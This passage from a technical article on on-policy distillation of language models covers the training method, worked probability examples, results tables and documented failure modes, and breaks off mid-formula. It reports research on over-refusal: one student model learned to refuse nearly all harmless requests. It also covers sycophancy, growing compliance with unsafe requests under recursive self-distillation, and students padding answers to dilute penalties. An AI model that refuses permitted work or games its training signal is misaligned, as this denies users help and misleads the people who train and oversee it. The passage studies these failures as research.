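Real facts were also harder than the invented ones. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions, Qwen3-4B answered 3.4% correctly before training, 18.8% after one pass of SFT and 10.5% after MixSD with $\lambda = 0.3$. MixSD left out any question for which all the drafts had failed. Its gain was less than half that of SFT, but it kept the average on the five general tests at 76.2, compared with 26.6 for SFT.

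## Having a teacher grade the model's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers during training, whereas rewritten demonstrations stay fixed. A teacher model grades every token of each answer. The trainer needs prompts and access to the teacher's token probabilities, but does not need demonstrations or a way to check answers.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) traces the method to two papers from 2023. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al.) applied distillation to text written by the student instead of the teacher. *MiniLLM* (Gu et al.) derived the update as a policy gradient in which the teacher's probabilities supply the reward. The method became more widely used after Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models with it in 2025. Zhang lists MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the later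 models whose technical reports describe some form of it. Developers use it to copy a large model's abilities into a small one, to merge several specialist models into one, and to keep later training from undoing earlier training.

### One training step

The version that Thinking Machines published works as follows:

1. The student answers each prompt several times (four by default), and the software records the probability it gave to every token it wrote.
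2. The teacher reads the answers. It writes nothing, but a single pass gives its own probability for each of those tokens after the same preceding text.
3. The software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The result is the token's advantage.
4. The student takes a policy gradient step with these advantages, and the updated student writes the next batch.

In symbols, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

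$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token's score is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it gives a lower one. Software for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can already do most of this if you set the task reward to zero and use the teacher as the penalty's reference model.

In the three-token example, the student gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The update then depends on which token the student happens to write:

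| Student writes | How often | Advantage | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | −2.20 | −0.22 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| B | 9% | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.10 | −0.001 |
| C | 1% | +4.38 | −3.94 | −0.39 | +4.34 |
| Average | | | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

The student writes A nine times in ten, and the update then makes A less likely. Most of the freed probability goes to B because B was already more likely than C. Zhang describes this as a general weakness of grading only the written token, since a bad grade makes that token less likely without indicating a better one. About two thirds of the average update to C comes from the one answer in a hundred that contains it.

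The full-vocabulary form avoids this randomness by comparing the two models' complete distributions at every position. This is the general distillation loss from the first section, summed over the tokens of text the student writes. The gradient treats that text as fixed. With reverse KL, the update at each position equals the average row of the table, whichever token the student wrote there. The trainer can also choose forward KL.

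This requires a teacher probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles*, a 2026 post about a training framework, describes a compromise where the teacher scores only a short list of candidates at each position. If the list holds the student's two most likely tokens, the teacher in the example scores A and B, and the calculation leaves out C.

Even with a large teacher, grading takes fairly little compute, because the teacher can read a finished text in one parallel pass, while the student needs one pass per token to write it. LMSYS found that the student's writing used the most compute. Thinking Machines also point out that the teacher can grade an incomplete answer, so training can use short or partial rollouts.

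One example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the cubes melt. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model that solves the problem, gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began misleading phrases in the student's answer. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the earlier working. The grades helped locate the mistake, but they measure how likely the teacher would be to produce each token, not whether the token is correct.

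### Why each token gets a separate grade

Each token's advantage reflects only how well the two models agree on that token. *MiniLLM* instead minimizes the reverse KL between the models' distributions over whole answers, so a token also gets credit for how well they agree on later tokens. Thinking Machines tried counting later tokens too, but saw no improvement.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) show in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that grading the whole answer can do harm. The whole-answer objective favours tokens after which the student and teacher happen to agree, even if the teacher rarely writes those tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, but the student learned to refuse nearly all of them when whole answers were graded. When each token was graded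 separately, the student refused fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones than before training.

A rough calculation shows why. If the teacher refuses a certain request 17.5% of the time, a student that always refuses it has a divergence of $\log(1/0.175) = 1.7$, plus very little for the refusal's standard wording. A helpful answer of 500 tokens with an average divergence of 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 5. Refusing therefore gives a lower divergence until the student has learned to match the teacher closely on long answers.

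Strauss and colleagues also prove that, in a toy task that requires $L$ correct left-or-right choices in a row, training time grows at least exponentially in $L^2$ with whole-answer grading, but only about as fast as $L \log L$ with token grading. The bias can help, though, when the route on which the two models already agree is also correct.

### Teaching a token the student finds unlikely

The two KL directions differ most for tokens like C, which the teacher gives a high probability and the student a low one. With the signs of the first section's gradients reversed, so that a positive number raises the logit, forward KL pushes token $v$ by $\pi_T(v) - \pi_S(v)$ and reverse KL pushes it by $\pi_S(v)\left( \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} + \text{Reverse KL} \right)$:

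| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Push from forward KL | −0.80 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Push from reverse KL | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

Forward KL pushes C about twelve times as hard as reverse KL does, because the reverse-KL gradient is multiplied by $\pi_S(v)$, the same factor by which dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the SFT loss. The logarithm in that gradient offsets only a little of the difference.

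If the logits could move independently, C's probability would pass one half after 5 steps of size 1 with forward KL and after 13 with reverse KL. The gap widens quickly for rarer tokens. If C started at one in a million, it would take 12 steps with forward KL and roughly 28,000 with reverse KL.

Strauss and colleagues prove a general version. With forward KL, the time to learn a token grows with the logarithm of $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the student's initial probability for it. With reverse KL, it grows at least as fast as a power of $1/p_0$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent is $1/(1+\ln(|\mathcal{V}|-1))$, which is 0.59 for a vocabulary of three tokens but only 0.08 for one of 150,000, a realistic size. The bound is therefore weak for real models, and the paper's experiment is better evidence.

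In that experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to complete code that called Python functions released after the model. The teacher, the newer Qwen3-8B, had learned many of them. The results cover prompts for which the student initially gave the first token of the right function name a probability of at most one in a thousand. With forward KL, the student soon named the right function as often as the teacher did, but with reverse KL it learned far more slowly. In both cases the student wrote the text and the loss covered the full vocabulary, so the rarity of the right name in the student's text doesn't explain the difference.

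An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL worked about as well as forward KL alone. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average and is often described as a compromise between the two directions, was as slow as reverse KL. When the student was already fairly good at a task, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better, especially when the teacher was much larger.

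So on-policy distillation can teach new facts, but the sampled-token form, which takes less compute, is poorly suited to it. Thinking Machines recomm
ends using SFT first to make the necessary tokens reasonably likely, then distilling.

### Reasoning scores and their cost

The Qwen3 models followed this order. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe how Alibaba trained its six smaller models, with between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters. Each first trained on answers written by larger models, then wrote its own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. To compare this second stage with reinforcement learning, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model both ways from the same checkpoint, using only maths and code prompts:

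| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on larger models' answers | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test with a tenth of the GPU hours. However, those hours cover only the student's training, and the teacher had already gone through its own reinforcement learning. Distillation saves compute for a company that needs several small models, or for anyone who can download a good teacher. The result doesn't show that one could have produced the teacher with as little compute.

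*Qwen3 Technical Report* also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 and 83.3% of AIME 2025 before distillation, and 93.3% and 86.7% after it. Training with reinforcement learning instead left both scores unchanged. Each set has only 30 problems, so the gain from distillation is one problem in each.

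Thinking Machines reproduced the main result with public tools. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from another reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. They extrapolated the SFT curve and estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. Distillation used about a ninth of the computation that SFT would need if the answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them.

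Both ratios depend on the extrapolation. SFT can go beyond 70%, since Thinking Machines note that DeepSeek's SFT-trained version of the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 86% after training on an undisclosed number of prompts. The evidence is therefore more about how much compute each method needs than about the highest score it can reach.

In a further experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because distillation also allows shorter rollouts and smaller batches, they estimate that it used 50 to 100 times less computation. They explain that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a strategy that works, while distillation only has to copy it. Distillation also needed very little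 data, as 5,120 answers to a single maths prompt were enough to bring the student close to the teacher's AIME score.

These results are from 2025, and newer models have since come into use. By June 2026, Thinking Machines had replaced the Qwen3 models in their published recipes with Qwen3.5-9B. LMSYS found that a newer Qwen3.5 model was already so good at a collection of maths problems that distilling maths skill into it changed little, so they taught it to give shorter answers instead. They used reinforcement learning to train a teacher that solved the problems in about 6,200 tokens, compared with about 18,700 for the original model. They then distilled this teacher back into the original model without any reward for correct answers. The student's answers shrank to about 6,000 tokens, with most of the drop coming after the first update, and its score on held-out problems rose from 84.6%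 to 89.5%.

### Restoring behaviour that fine-tuning has damaged

The experiment most relevant to forgetting uses an earlier version of the student as the teacher. It continues the experiment in which Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents. Mixing in 30% chat data, the model's own answers to general prompts, had prevented most but not all of the damage to instruction following. With LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, the model learned less and still lost some of its instruction following.

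They then added a second phase, with the model fine-tuned on the mixture as the student and the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The student answered the general chat prompts again, and the teacher graded every token. This phase used no company documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IF-eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
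| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The mixture had lowered the model's instruction-following score by six points, and distillation recovered four of them. The model's score on the documents also rose by five points.

SFT taught the student the facts, and distillation then restored its ability to follow instructions. The teacher can't have supplied the extra five points on the documents, because it had never seen them and scored only 18%. A more likely explanation is that the student had learned more from the documents than it could express, and answered better once it followed instructions properly again.

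The gradients help explain why reverse KL suits the repair. Suppose the original model (the teacher) gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 after a chat prompt, and fine-tuning on documents has changed them to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70 in the student. Reverse KL pushes A up by 0.98 and C down by 1.14, compared with 0.65 and 0.69 for forward KL. Its push is weak when the student rarely writes the right token, but strong when the student often writes a token that is rare under the teacher. Fine-tuning damage often looks like the latter, because the old answer is still possible but a worse one has become common.

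The new facts probably survived because the student answered only chat prompts, so the teacher never graded an answer about the documents. Distilling on questions about the documents would have been a mistake, because the teacher would have penalised the facts that SFT had just taught.

The teacher also stays fixed, so the student always trains toward the same target. SFT on a model's own samples has no teacher to correct each new answer, and Thinking Machines found that it made instruction following worse. They suggest alternating indefinitely between SFT to learn new material and distillation to repair the damage, but they report only one round.

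The result comes from one model, one set of documents and one test of retained behaviour. No control run used the same extra computation for more SFT with chat data, although instruction following declined during SFT with every mixture tested. Trainers also need to know roughly what behaviour the model has lost to choose prompts that bring it out, and the method may not repair other damage.

### Correcting alignment failures

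Trainers can also use a frozen earlier model as the teacher to change the model's behaviour, if they give the teacher a better prompt. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this to the safety tax, the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. The student answers harmful requests, and a frozen copy of the same model grades the answers with safety guidance in its prompt. The student learns to behave as if it had the guidance in its own prompt.

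This works only if the guidance changes the copy's behaviour. The paper therefore measures how often a prompt turns the model's unsafe responses into safe ones, and uses this flip rate to search for good prompts. With the same data, the method balanced safety and reasoning better than off-policy distillation from the same model or an outside one, across two families of reasoning models and five sizes. The largest advantages were 8.85 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Of the work from 2026, this comes closest to measurably correcting an alignment failure with little general damage, although the only damage measured was to reasoning ability.

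*PolicyAlign* (2026) uses a similar method and explains why reverse KL suits safety training. A safe model doesn't have to reproduce every acceptable reply the teacher might give, but it must stop giving probability to unacceptable ones, which is what reverse KL penalizes most heavily.

Evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent and test methods for correcting ten such failures in small open models. In one comparison, on Qwen3.5-2B, they restricted which training losses the agents could use. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed:

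| Permitted methods | Best result |
|---|---|
| SFT on any data | 4.5% |
| SFT plus KL distillation from a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Adding the frozen teacher quadrupled the best result, and the highest-scoring method overall also used distillation. Its teacher was a copy of the model with internal activations shifted away from sycophancy. Each row comes from a single run of the search, but the difference between the first two rows is large.

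The comparison doesn't establish that on-policy text mattered, because the permitted KL losses didn't require the student to write its own answers. One agent wrote out a fully on-policy recipe while searching the literature. In this recipe, the student answers a question after the user has pressed a mistaken view, and the frozen original model grades that answer as if the user had asked neutrally. The training also includes some neutral questions to keep other behaviour from changing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report no separate result for this recipe.

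The results also don't show that the corrections were free of side effects. Methods were rejected if they clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, school maths or instruction following. But the best methods still lowered instruction following for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The instruction-following test used only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

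Keeping the teacher frozen matters. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) examines training in which the teacher is the current version of the student, so both change together. The models complied with more unsafe requests as training went on. Compliance didn't rise when the teacher stayed frozen at the starting model and training kept distilling the same 20 safe answers, or when the model trained on those answers with SFT. According to the paper, standard tests of general ability may not reveal the change.

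A frozen teacher can still give poor grades. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that a safety-prompted teacher becomes less able to correct an answer as the answer gets longer, and that differences in style can obscure the differences that matter for safety.

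## When a teacher's grades fail to teach

In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades only what the student writes. If the student never takes the right step, no grade can reinforce it, however good the teacher is. Several papers from 2026 describe strong teachers that taught a student almost nothing or made it worse, but their explanations differ. Nearly all of these papers study small models and maths problems.

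### Steps the student never takes

Suppose a teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, while the student gives them 0.90, 0.10 and one in a million. Training with reverse KL first evens out the student's probabilities for A and B, because the teacher's are equal. Once both reach 0.5, training almost stops. The divergence has fallen only from 1.98 to 1.61, and the student still almost never generates C, which the teacher would generate 80% of the time.

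Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar case in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*. The student's most likely token lost its probability to other tokens, while the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token stayed near zero. Grading the whole vocabulary with reverse KL doesn't remove the problem.

In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined tokens that the teacher favoured and the student underrated. The median probability of these tokens under the student was 0.0002. With four answers per prompt, 95.5% of them had less than a 1% chance of appearing.

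Distillation should therefore bring out solutions the student can already reach, more than add new ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, tested this by allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Distilled versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base were well ahead of the untrained model up to about 64 attempts, but the untrained model eventually caught up.

SFT on the teacher's answers usually comes before on-policy distillation, because it raises the probability of the teacher's preferred tokens enough for the student to write them. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 answers by Qwen3-4B, then distilled from the same teacher on about 30,000 other prompts. This student performed much better than one trained with distillation alone, but it had also seen 200,000 more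 examples, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training.

Starting with SFT doesn't always help. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried it with two teachers in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*. One student reached 40.2% with SFT first and 42.7% without it, and the other reached 22.6% with it and 22.7% without. Both students were already post-trained, whereas Li and colleagues started from a base model, which probably had more to gain from SFT.

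### Matching the teacher to the student

Li and colleagues propose two conditions for success. The teacher and student must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have learned something that the student's training didn't cover.

They measure compatibility by how much the teacher's and student's most likely next tokens overlap on text the student writes. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, they compared Qwen3-4B, a post-trained chat model, with Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning. The two teachers had broadly similar maths scores, but the second overlapped more with the student at the start, and the student learned more from it. The two teachers' overlaps with the student later converged, but the difference in the student's accuracy remained.

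For the other condition, they compared teachers before and after extra reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues used several of the same pairs and give exact figures. The last column shows the largest fall in the distillation loss during 200 updates:

| Student | Teacher | Accuracy gain (points) | Share of gap to teacher closed | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 14% | 30% |
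| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL on maths | 22.8 | 48% | 65% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 2.8 | 16% | 34% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B (R1-Distill-7B after RL) | 6.3 | 20% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (the student after RL) | 12.0 | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B, on code | Qwen3-14B | 0.8 | 13% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, on code | The student after RL on code | 7.7 | 77% | 99.5% |

In both pairs of rows that include a teacher with extra reinforcement learning, the student gained more from that teacher. The student gained very little from a larger model from the same training pipeline.

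Li and colleagues also reversed the process, using JustRL-1.5B as the student and its earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When they replaced the teacher with R1-Distill-7B, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student's score fell about as far. Thinking Machines used the same method to restore instruction following, but with general chat prompts. Here the student answered maths problems, so distillation erased the skill that reinforcement learning had added.

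The overlap can be measured before a run, but it is harder to determine whether a teacher offers "something new". Li and colleagues infer this from the teacher's training history, but the results could also be explained by how close the teacher's weights are to the student's. The best teachers in the table are the student after more training, so their weights are very close to the student's. Zhao and colleagues found that the weights differed by 0.03% for the code teacher and 0.5% for JustRL-1.5B.

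Wang and colleagues report that the strongest teacher can be the worst one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of four teachers. The strongest, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO, averaged 65.4 on seven maths tests, but its student hardly improved. The most effective teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model, also trained with GRPO, that averaged 50.2 on the same tests.

Their final scores are closer. With ordinary distillation, the student averaged 28.1 with the smaller of these two teachers and 26.7 with the larger. According to the text, the larger teacher's student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, but the results list it at 9.4% or more. When the student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the larger teacher produced slightly better results, averaging 34.4 over four competition tests compared with 33.4 for the smaller. The student matched the smaller teacher's own score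 but remained 20 points behind the larger teacher's.

Wang and colleagues attribute the bad teaching to the teacher's grades. The 4-billion-parameter teacher gave wrong answers a higher average grade than correct ones, which would mislead a student. But a student may not learn even when the grades favour correct answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer outscored a wrong one 75% of the time with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher and 73% of the time with JustRL-1.5B, yet the student learned only from JustRL-1.5B.

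### Grading flawed text

DAgger, the robotics method from the first section, relies on an expert who knows how to recover from the learner's mistakes. A language model used as a teacher predicts how the text it is given would continue. If that text contains a mistake, the most likely continuation may build on the mistake.

In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this with two 7-billion-parameter models. In one answer the student got stuck repeating itself, and the teacher's grades hardly discouraged the repetition because the teacher gave the repeated tokens about the same probabilities as the student did. The gaps between the two models' log-probabilities also became more extreme later in long answers.

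Li and colleagues cut off student answers of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. If the teacher can barely improve on the student that late in an answer, the student probably won't learn much from the teacher's grades there.

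*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when most of the text is flawed. The researchers selected 904 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at most 75% of the time and trained it only on those, mostly with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each result were an independent coin toss. In five of them, tested on AIME 2024, it fell by 6.7 to 13.3 points. The student's divergence from the teacher kept falling during training, so it was becoming more like the teacher while getting less accurate.

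The eight configurations are weaker evidence than they look. One used reinforcement learning without a teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the untrained student scored between 40.0% and 46.7% on repeated runs. Three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points. On AIME 2025, two trained models each solved one more problem than the untrained student.

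To check their software, Yang and colleagues also distilled Qwen2.5-1.5B into Qwen2.5-0.5B on ordinary school maths problems. Accuracy on 1,319 problems rose from 43.6% to 48.2%. This shows that the training code works, but not that the choice of hard problems caused the earlier losses, because the student, teacher and test were all different. To test that, they would need to train the same Qwen3-1.7B on an unfiltered set of problems.

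The student could use better information when it was provided. On problems it sometimes or always failed, adding a worked solution to the prompt raised its accuracy by 26.9 points. The teacher in these experiments was normally given only the problem and the student's attempt.

### Training that stalls

In the runs Zhao and colleagues studied, the loss often stopped falling while the student's predictions still differed from the teacher's. On average, the loss fell by only 25% with larger teachers, compared with 96% when the teacher was a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. Their rough measure of gradient strength relative to the remaining loss dropped about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained.

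A teacher can still help when the loss stalls. The largest gain in their table, 22.8 points, came from a run that stalled with about a third of its loss left. They trained every model for only 200 updates at one learning rate, and they say their measurements don't explain why the gradient weakens. The example with A, B and C shows one way this can happen. The loss stalls at 1.61 when only an unsampled token could reduce it further.

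Li and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the grades of different tokens pull the weights in conflicting directions and partly cancel. They didn't test this, but Zhang, Liao and colleagues provide related evidence. If $h_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $y_i$ with respect to the weights, $A_i$ the token's grade and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step changes the log-probability by about

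$$\eta A_i \|h_i\|^2 + \eta \sum_{j \neq i} A_j \langle h_i, h_j \rangle$$

The first term moves the token in the direction of its own grade. The sum is the effect of all the other graded tokens, which update the same model weights. When Zhang, Liao and colleagues updated the model on a single token, that token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its grade. When they updated it on full batches, a token's probability did so only about half the time.

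A few extreme grades can therefore disturb the rest. In one batch, with JustRL-1.5B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a single end-of-text token with a grade of −22.5 accounted for 32% of the influence that the 200 tokens examined had on one another.

### Wrong endings and empty agreement

A small mismatch in how the student and teacher end their answers can ruin a training run. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ends an answer with one special token, while the teacher, the post-trained Qwen3-8B, uses another. When the student stops, its end token gets a very low grade because the teacher would almost never produce that token there. The student learns to avoid its own end token, but it doesn't learn to use the teacher's because it almost never produces that token during training. Its answers therefore grow until they hit the length limit.

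Zhang, Liao and colleagues tracked this collapse with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. As the answers became longer and more repetitive, the student and teacher still agreed on most tokens. Giving both models the same ending, or leaving ending tokens out of the loss, prevented the collapse.

The teacher and student continue to agree because repetition is easy to predict, so repetitive answers can lower the loss even though they are worse. Yu and colleagues describe a student that repeated one sentence until its median KL divergence from the teacher was 0.0004. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence 63-fold. When they let the teacher continue from such loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. During ordinary distillation, the share of answers containing loops rose from 17% to 48%.

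Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with averaging. If the reasoning in a wrong answer has a total grade of −100 over 500 tokens, the average is −0.2. Adding 4,500 filler tokens graded zero raises it to −0.02. They argue that the student exploits this by padding its answers or by stopping after a safe opening. But the usual update gives a token no credit for what follows it, so it doesn't directly reward either strategy. Padding does dilute the penalties for the tokens that caused the error, and a mismatched ending could lengthen the answers in the first place.

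### Remedies that leave the text to the student

The simplest remedies limit the damage from bad grades. Fu and colleagues left troublesome special tokens out of the loss, and average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 36.4% to 40.7%. Leaving them out also helps when two models split the same text into different tokens, because a harmless difference in spelling can otherwise look like a serious disagreement.

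Wang and colleagues kept every token but reduced extreme grades, either by capping them or by replacing a grade $a$ with $\log(1+|a|)$ and restoring its sign. Under the second rule, a grade of −22.5 becomes −3.2. With the smaller GRPO teacher, capping raised the student's average from 28.1 to 28.6, and the logarithm raised it to 30.4. With the larger teacher, capping raised the average from 26.7 to 28.1, but the logarithm made almost no difference.

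Training on shorter answers avoids the end of long answers, where the teacher's grades are least reliable. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) stopped each training answer after a fixed share of the 15,360-token limit, but tested the student on full answers. In another version, they began with short answers and gradually lengthened them.

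| Training answers | R1-Distill-1.5B: accuracy / hours | OpenMath-1.5B: accuracy / hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full length | 54.8 / 29.7 | 73.0 / 39.6 |
| Gradually lengthened | 55.1 / 10.1 | 73.5 / 10.0 |
| First 25% | 55.0 / 10.2 | 73.9 / 10.4 |
| First 10% | 53.3 / 5.3 | 74.1 / 5.2 |

Most of the benefit of cutting answers short is speed. In a separate test, training on only a late segment of each answer could push the student below its starting accuracy, which fits the evidence that late grades are unreliable. Cutting answers short works only if the beginning contains what the student needs to learn. In a simulated navigation task where the student had to get around an obstacle later in the path, the success rate was 93% after training on the first 25% of each path, but zero after training on the first 20%.

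Li and colleagues varied the maximum length too and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable. The instability began in the last tokens of each answer and spread towards the front.

The choice of prompts also matters. When Li and colleagues put the same maths problems in the format used in the teacher's training, accuracy rose on all three tests. Using problems from the teacher's training set also helped, but it made the student's choice of tokens much less varied, so they suggest mixing in other problems. With the same compute, Wang and colleagues got better results from one answer to each of many problems than from eight answers to each of fewer problems.

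### Remedies that bring back the teacher's tokens

None of these changes gives the student tokens it would never write, so those have to come from the teacher. Fu and colleagues compare the teacher and student on the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, instead of on the single token the student wrote. This raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 41.7%. When both methods also masked special tokens, the difference was only 0.8 points, so much of the gain overlaps with the gain from masking.

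Li and colleagues found that grading only the token the student wrote worked about as well as comparing up to 64 candidates. But they took those candidates from the student's most likely tokens, which leaves out the ones the student would never write. Their student and teacher were also well matched.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues use the teacher's tokens only where they seem necessary. Their method switches from reverse to forward KL when the student gives the teacher's most likely tokens little total probability, or when it gives a large share of them far too little. In the example, it would switch because the student gives C far too low a probability. Average maths accuracy was 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than with ordinary distillation across three model sizes, whether or not the student had SFT first, and code accuracy was 2.9 to 3.4 points higher. Each training step took 2.5 to 6.8% longer.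 Using forward KL at every position did no better.

The largest reported improvement comes from Yu and colleagues' method, TIDE. It trains on the 20% of positions where the student most overrates its own token and the 20% where it most underrates the teacher's. For an overrated token, it replaces the grade $a$ with $2(e^{a/2}-1)$, which never falls below −2. At the positions where the student underrates the teacher's token, it directly raises the student's probability for the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

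When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ordinary distillation left average accuracy unchanged at 6.9%, while TIDE raised it to 20.3% and shortened answers from about 22,400 tokens to 7,300. Raising the teacher's tokens alone brought accuracy to 18.3%. Zhang, Liao and colleagues traced the collapse in this same pair of models to the ending token, so some of TIDE's advantage may come from fixing that problem. With a better-matched pair, TIDE beat ordinary distillation by only 1 point, 46.7% to 45.7%.

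Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, went further and used the teacher's single likeliest token as the target at every position of the student's answer. They combined this with GRPO and gradually reduced the teacher's influence. The teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came from a different model family than the student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are average scores on maths tests:

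| Method | Who writes the preceding text | Who supplies the target token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 19.0 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | student | student | 25.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | teacher | teacher | 39.5 |
| GRPO without a teacher | student | student | 43.4 |
| GRPO with the teacher's likeliest token | student | teacher | 45.6 |

Distilling only on the student's own tokens worked poorly with this badly matched teacher. Plain SFT improved the student far more than ordinary on-policy distillation did. The combined method did best, but most of its gain came from GRPO, and the teacher's tokens added 2.2 points.

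Forward KL and top-token targets are a compromise between SFT and on-policy distillation. The student still writes the preceding text, so it practices continuing from its own mistakes, but it also has to learn tokens that come from the teacher. Starting with SFT gives up more of the on-policy approach, because the teacher writes all the text in that stage. Both methods bring back the large updates on unlikely tokens that on-policy training was supposed to avoid. It is unknown how much forgetting these updates cause, because these experiments measured how well the student learned, not whether it kept the abilities it already had.

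## Using the model itself, shown the demonstration, as teacher

On-policy distillation works best when the teacher reasons much like the student but has information the student lacks. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher, but puts a demonstration in the teacher's prompt. The teacher grades answers that the student writes without the demonstration. The paper calls this method SDFT, which is also the name of the rewriting method, so a clearer name is demonstration-conditioned self-distillation, or self-distillation for short.

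### How it works

The teacher's prompt begins with the question. Next come a line introducing an example response and the demonstration. The prompt ends by telling the model to "answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process", which discourages it from copying the demonstration word for word. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The student gets only the question and writes one answer.
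2. At every position in that answer, the student and the teacher each compute a probability for every possible next token.
3. The student's weights change to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's.

With $c$ for the demonstration and $\phi$ for the teacher's weights, the loss is

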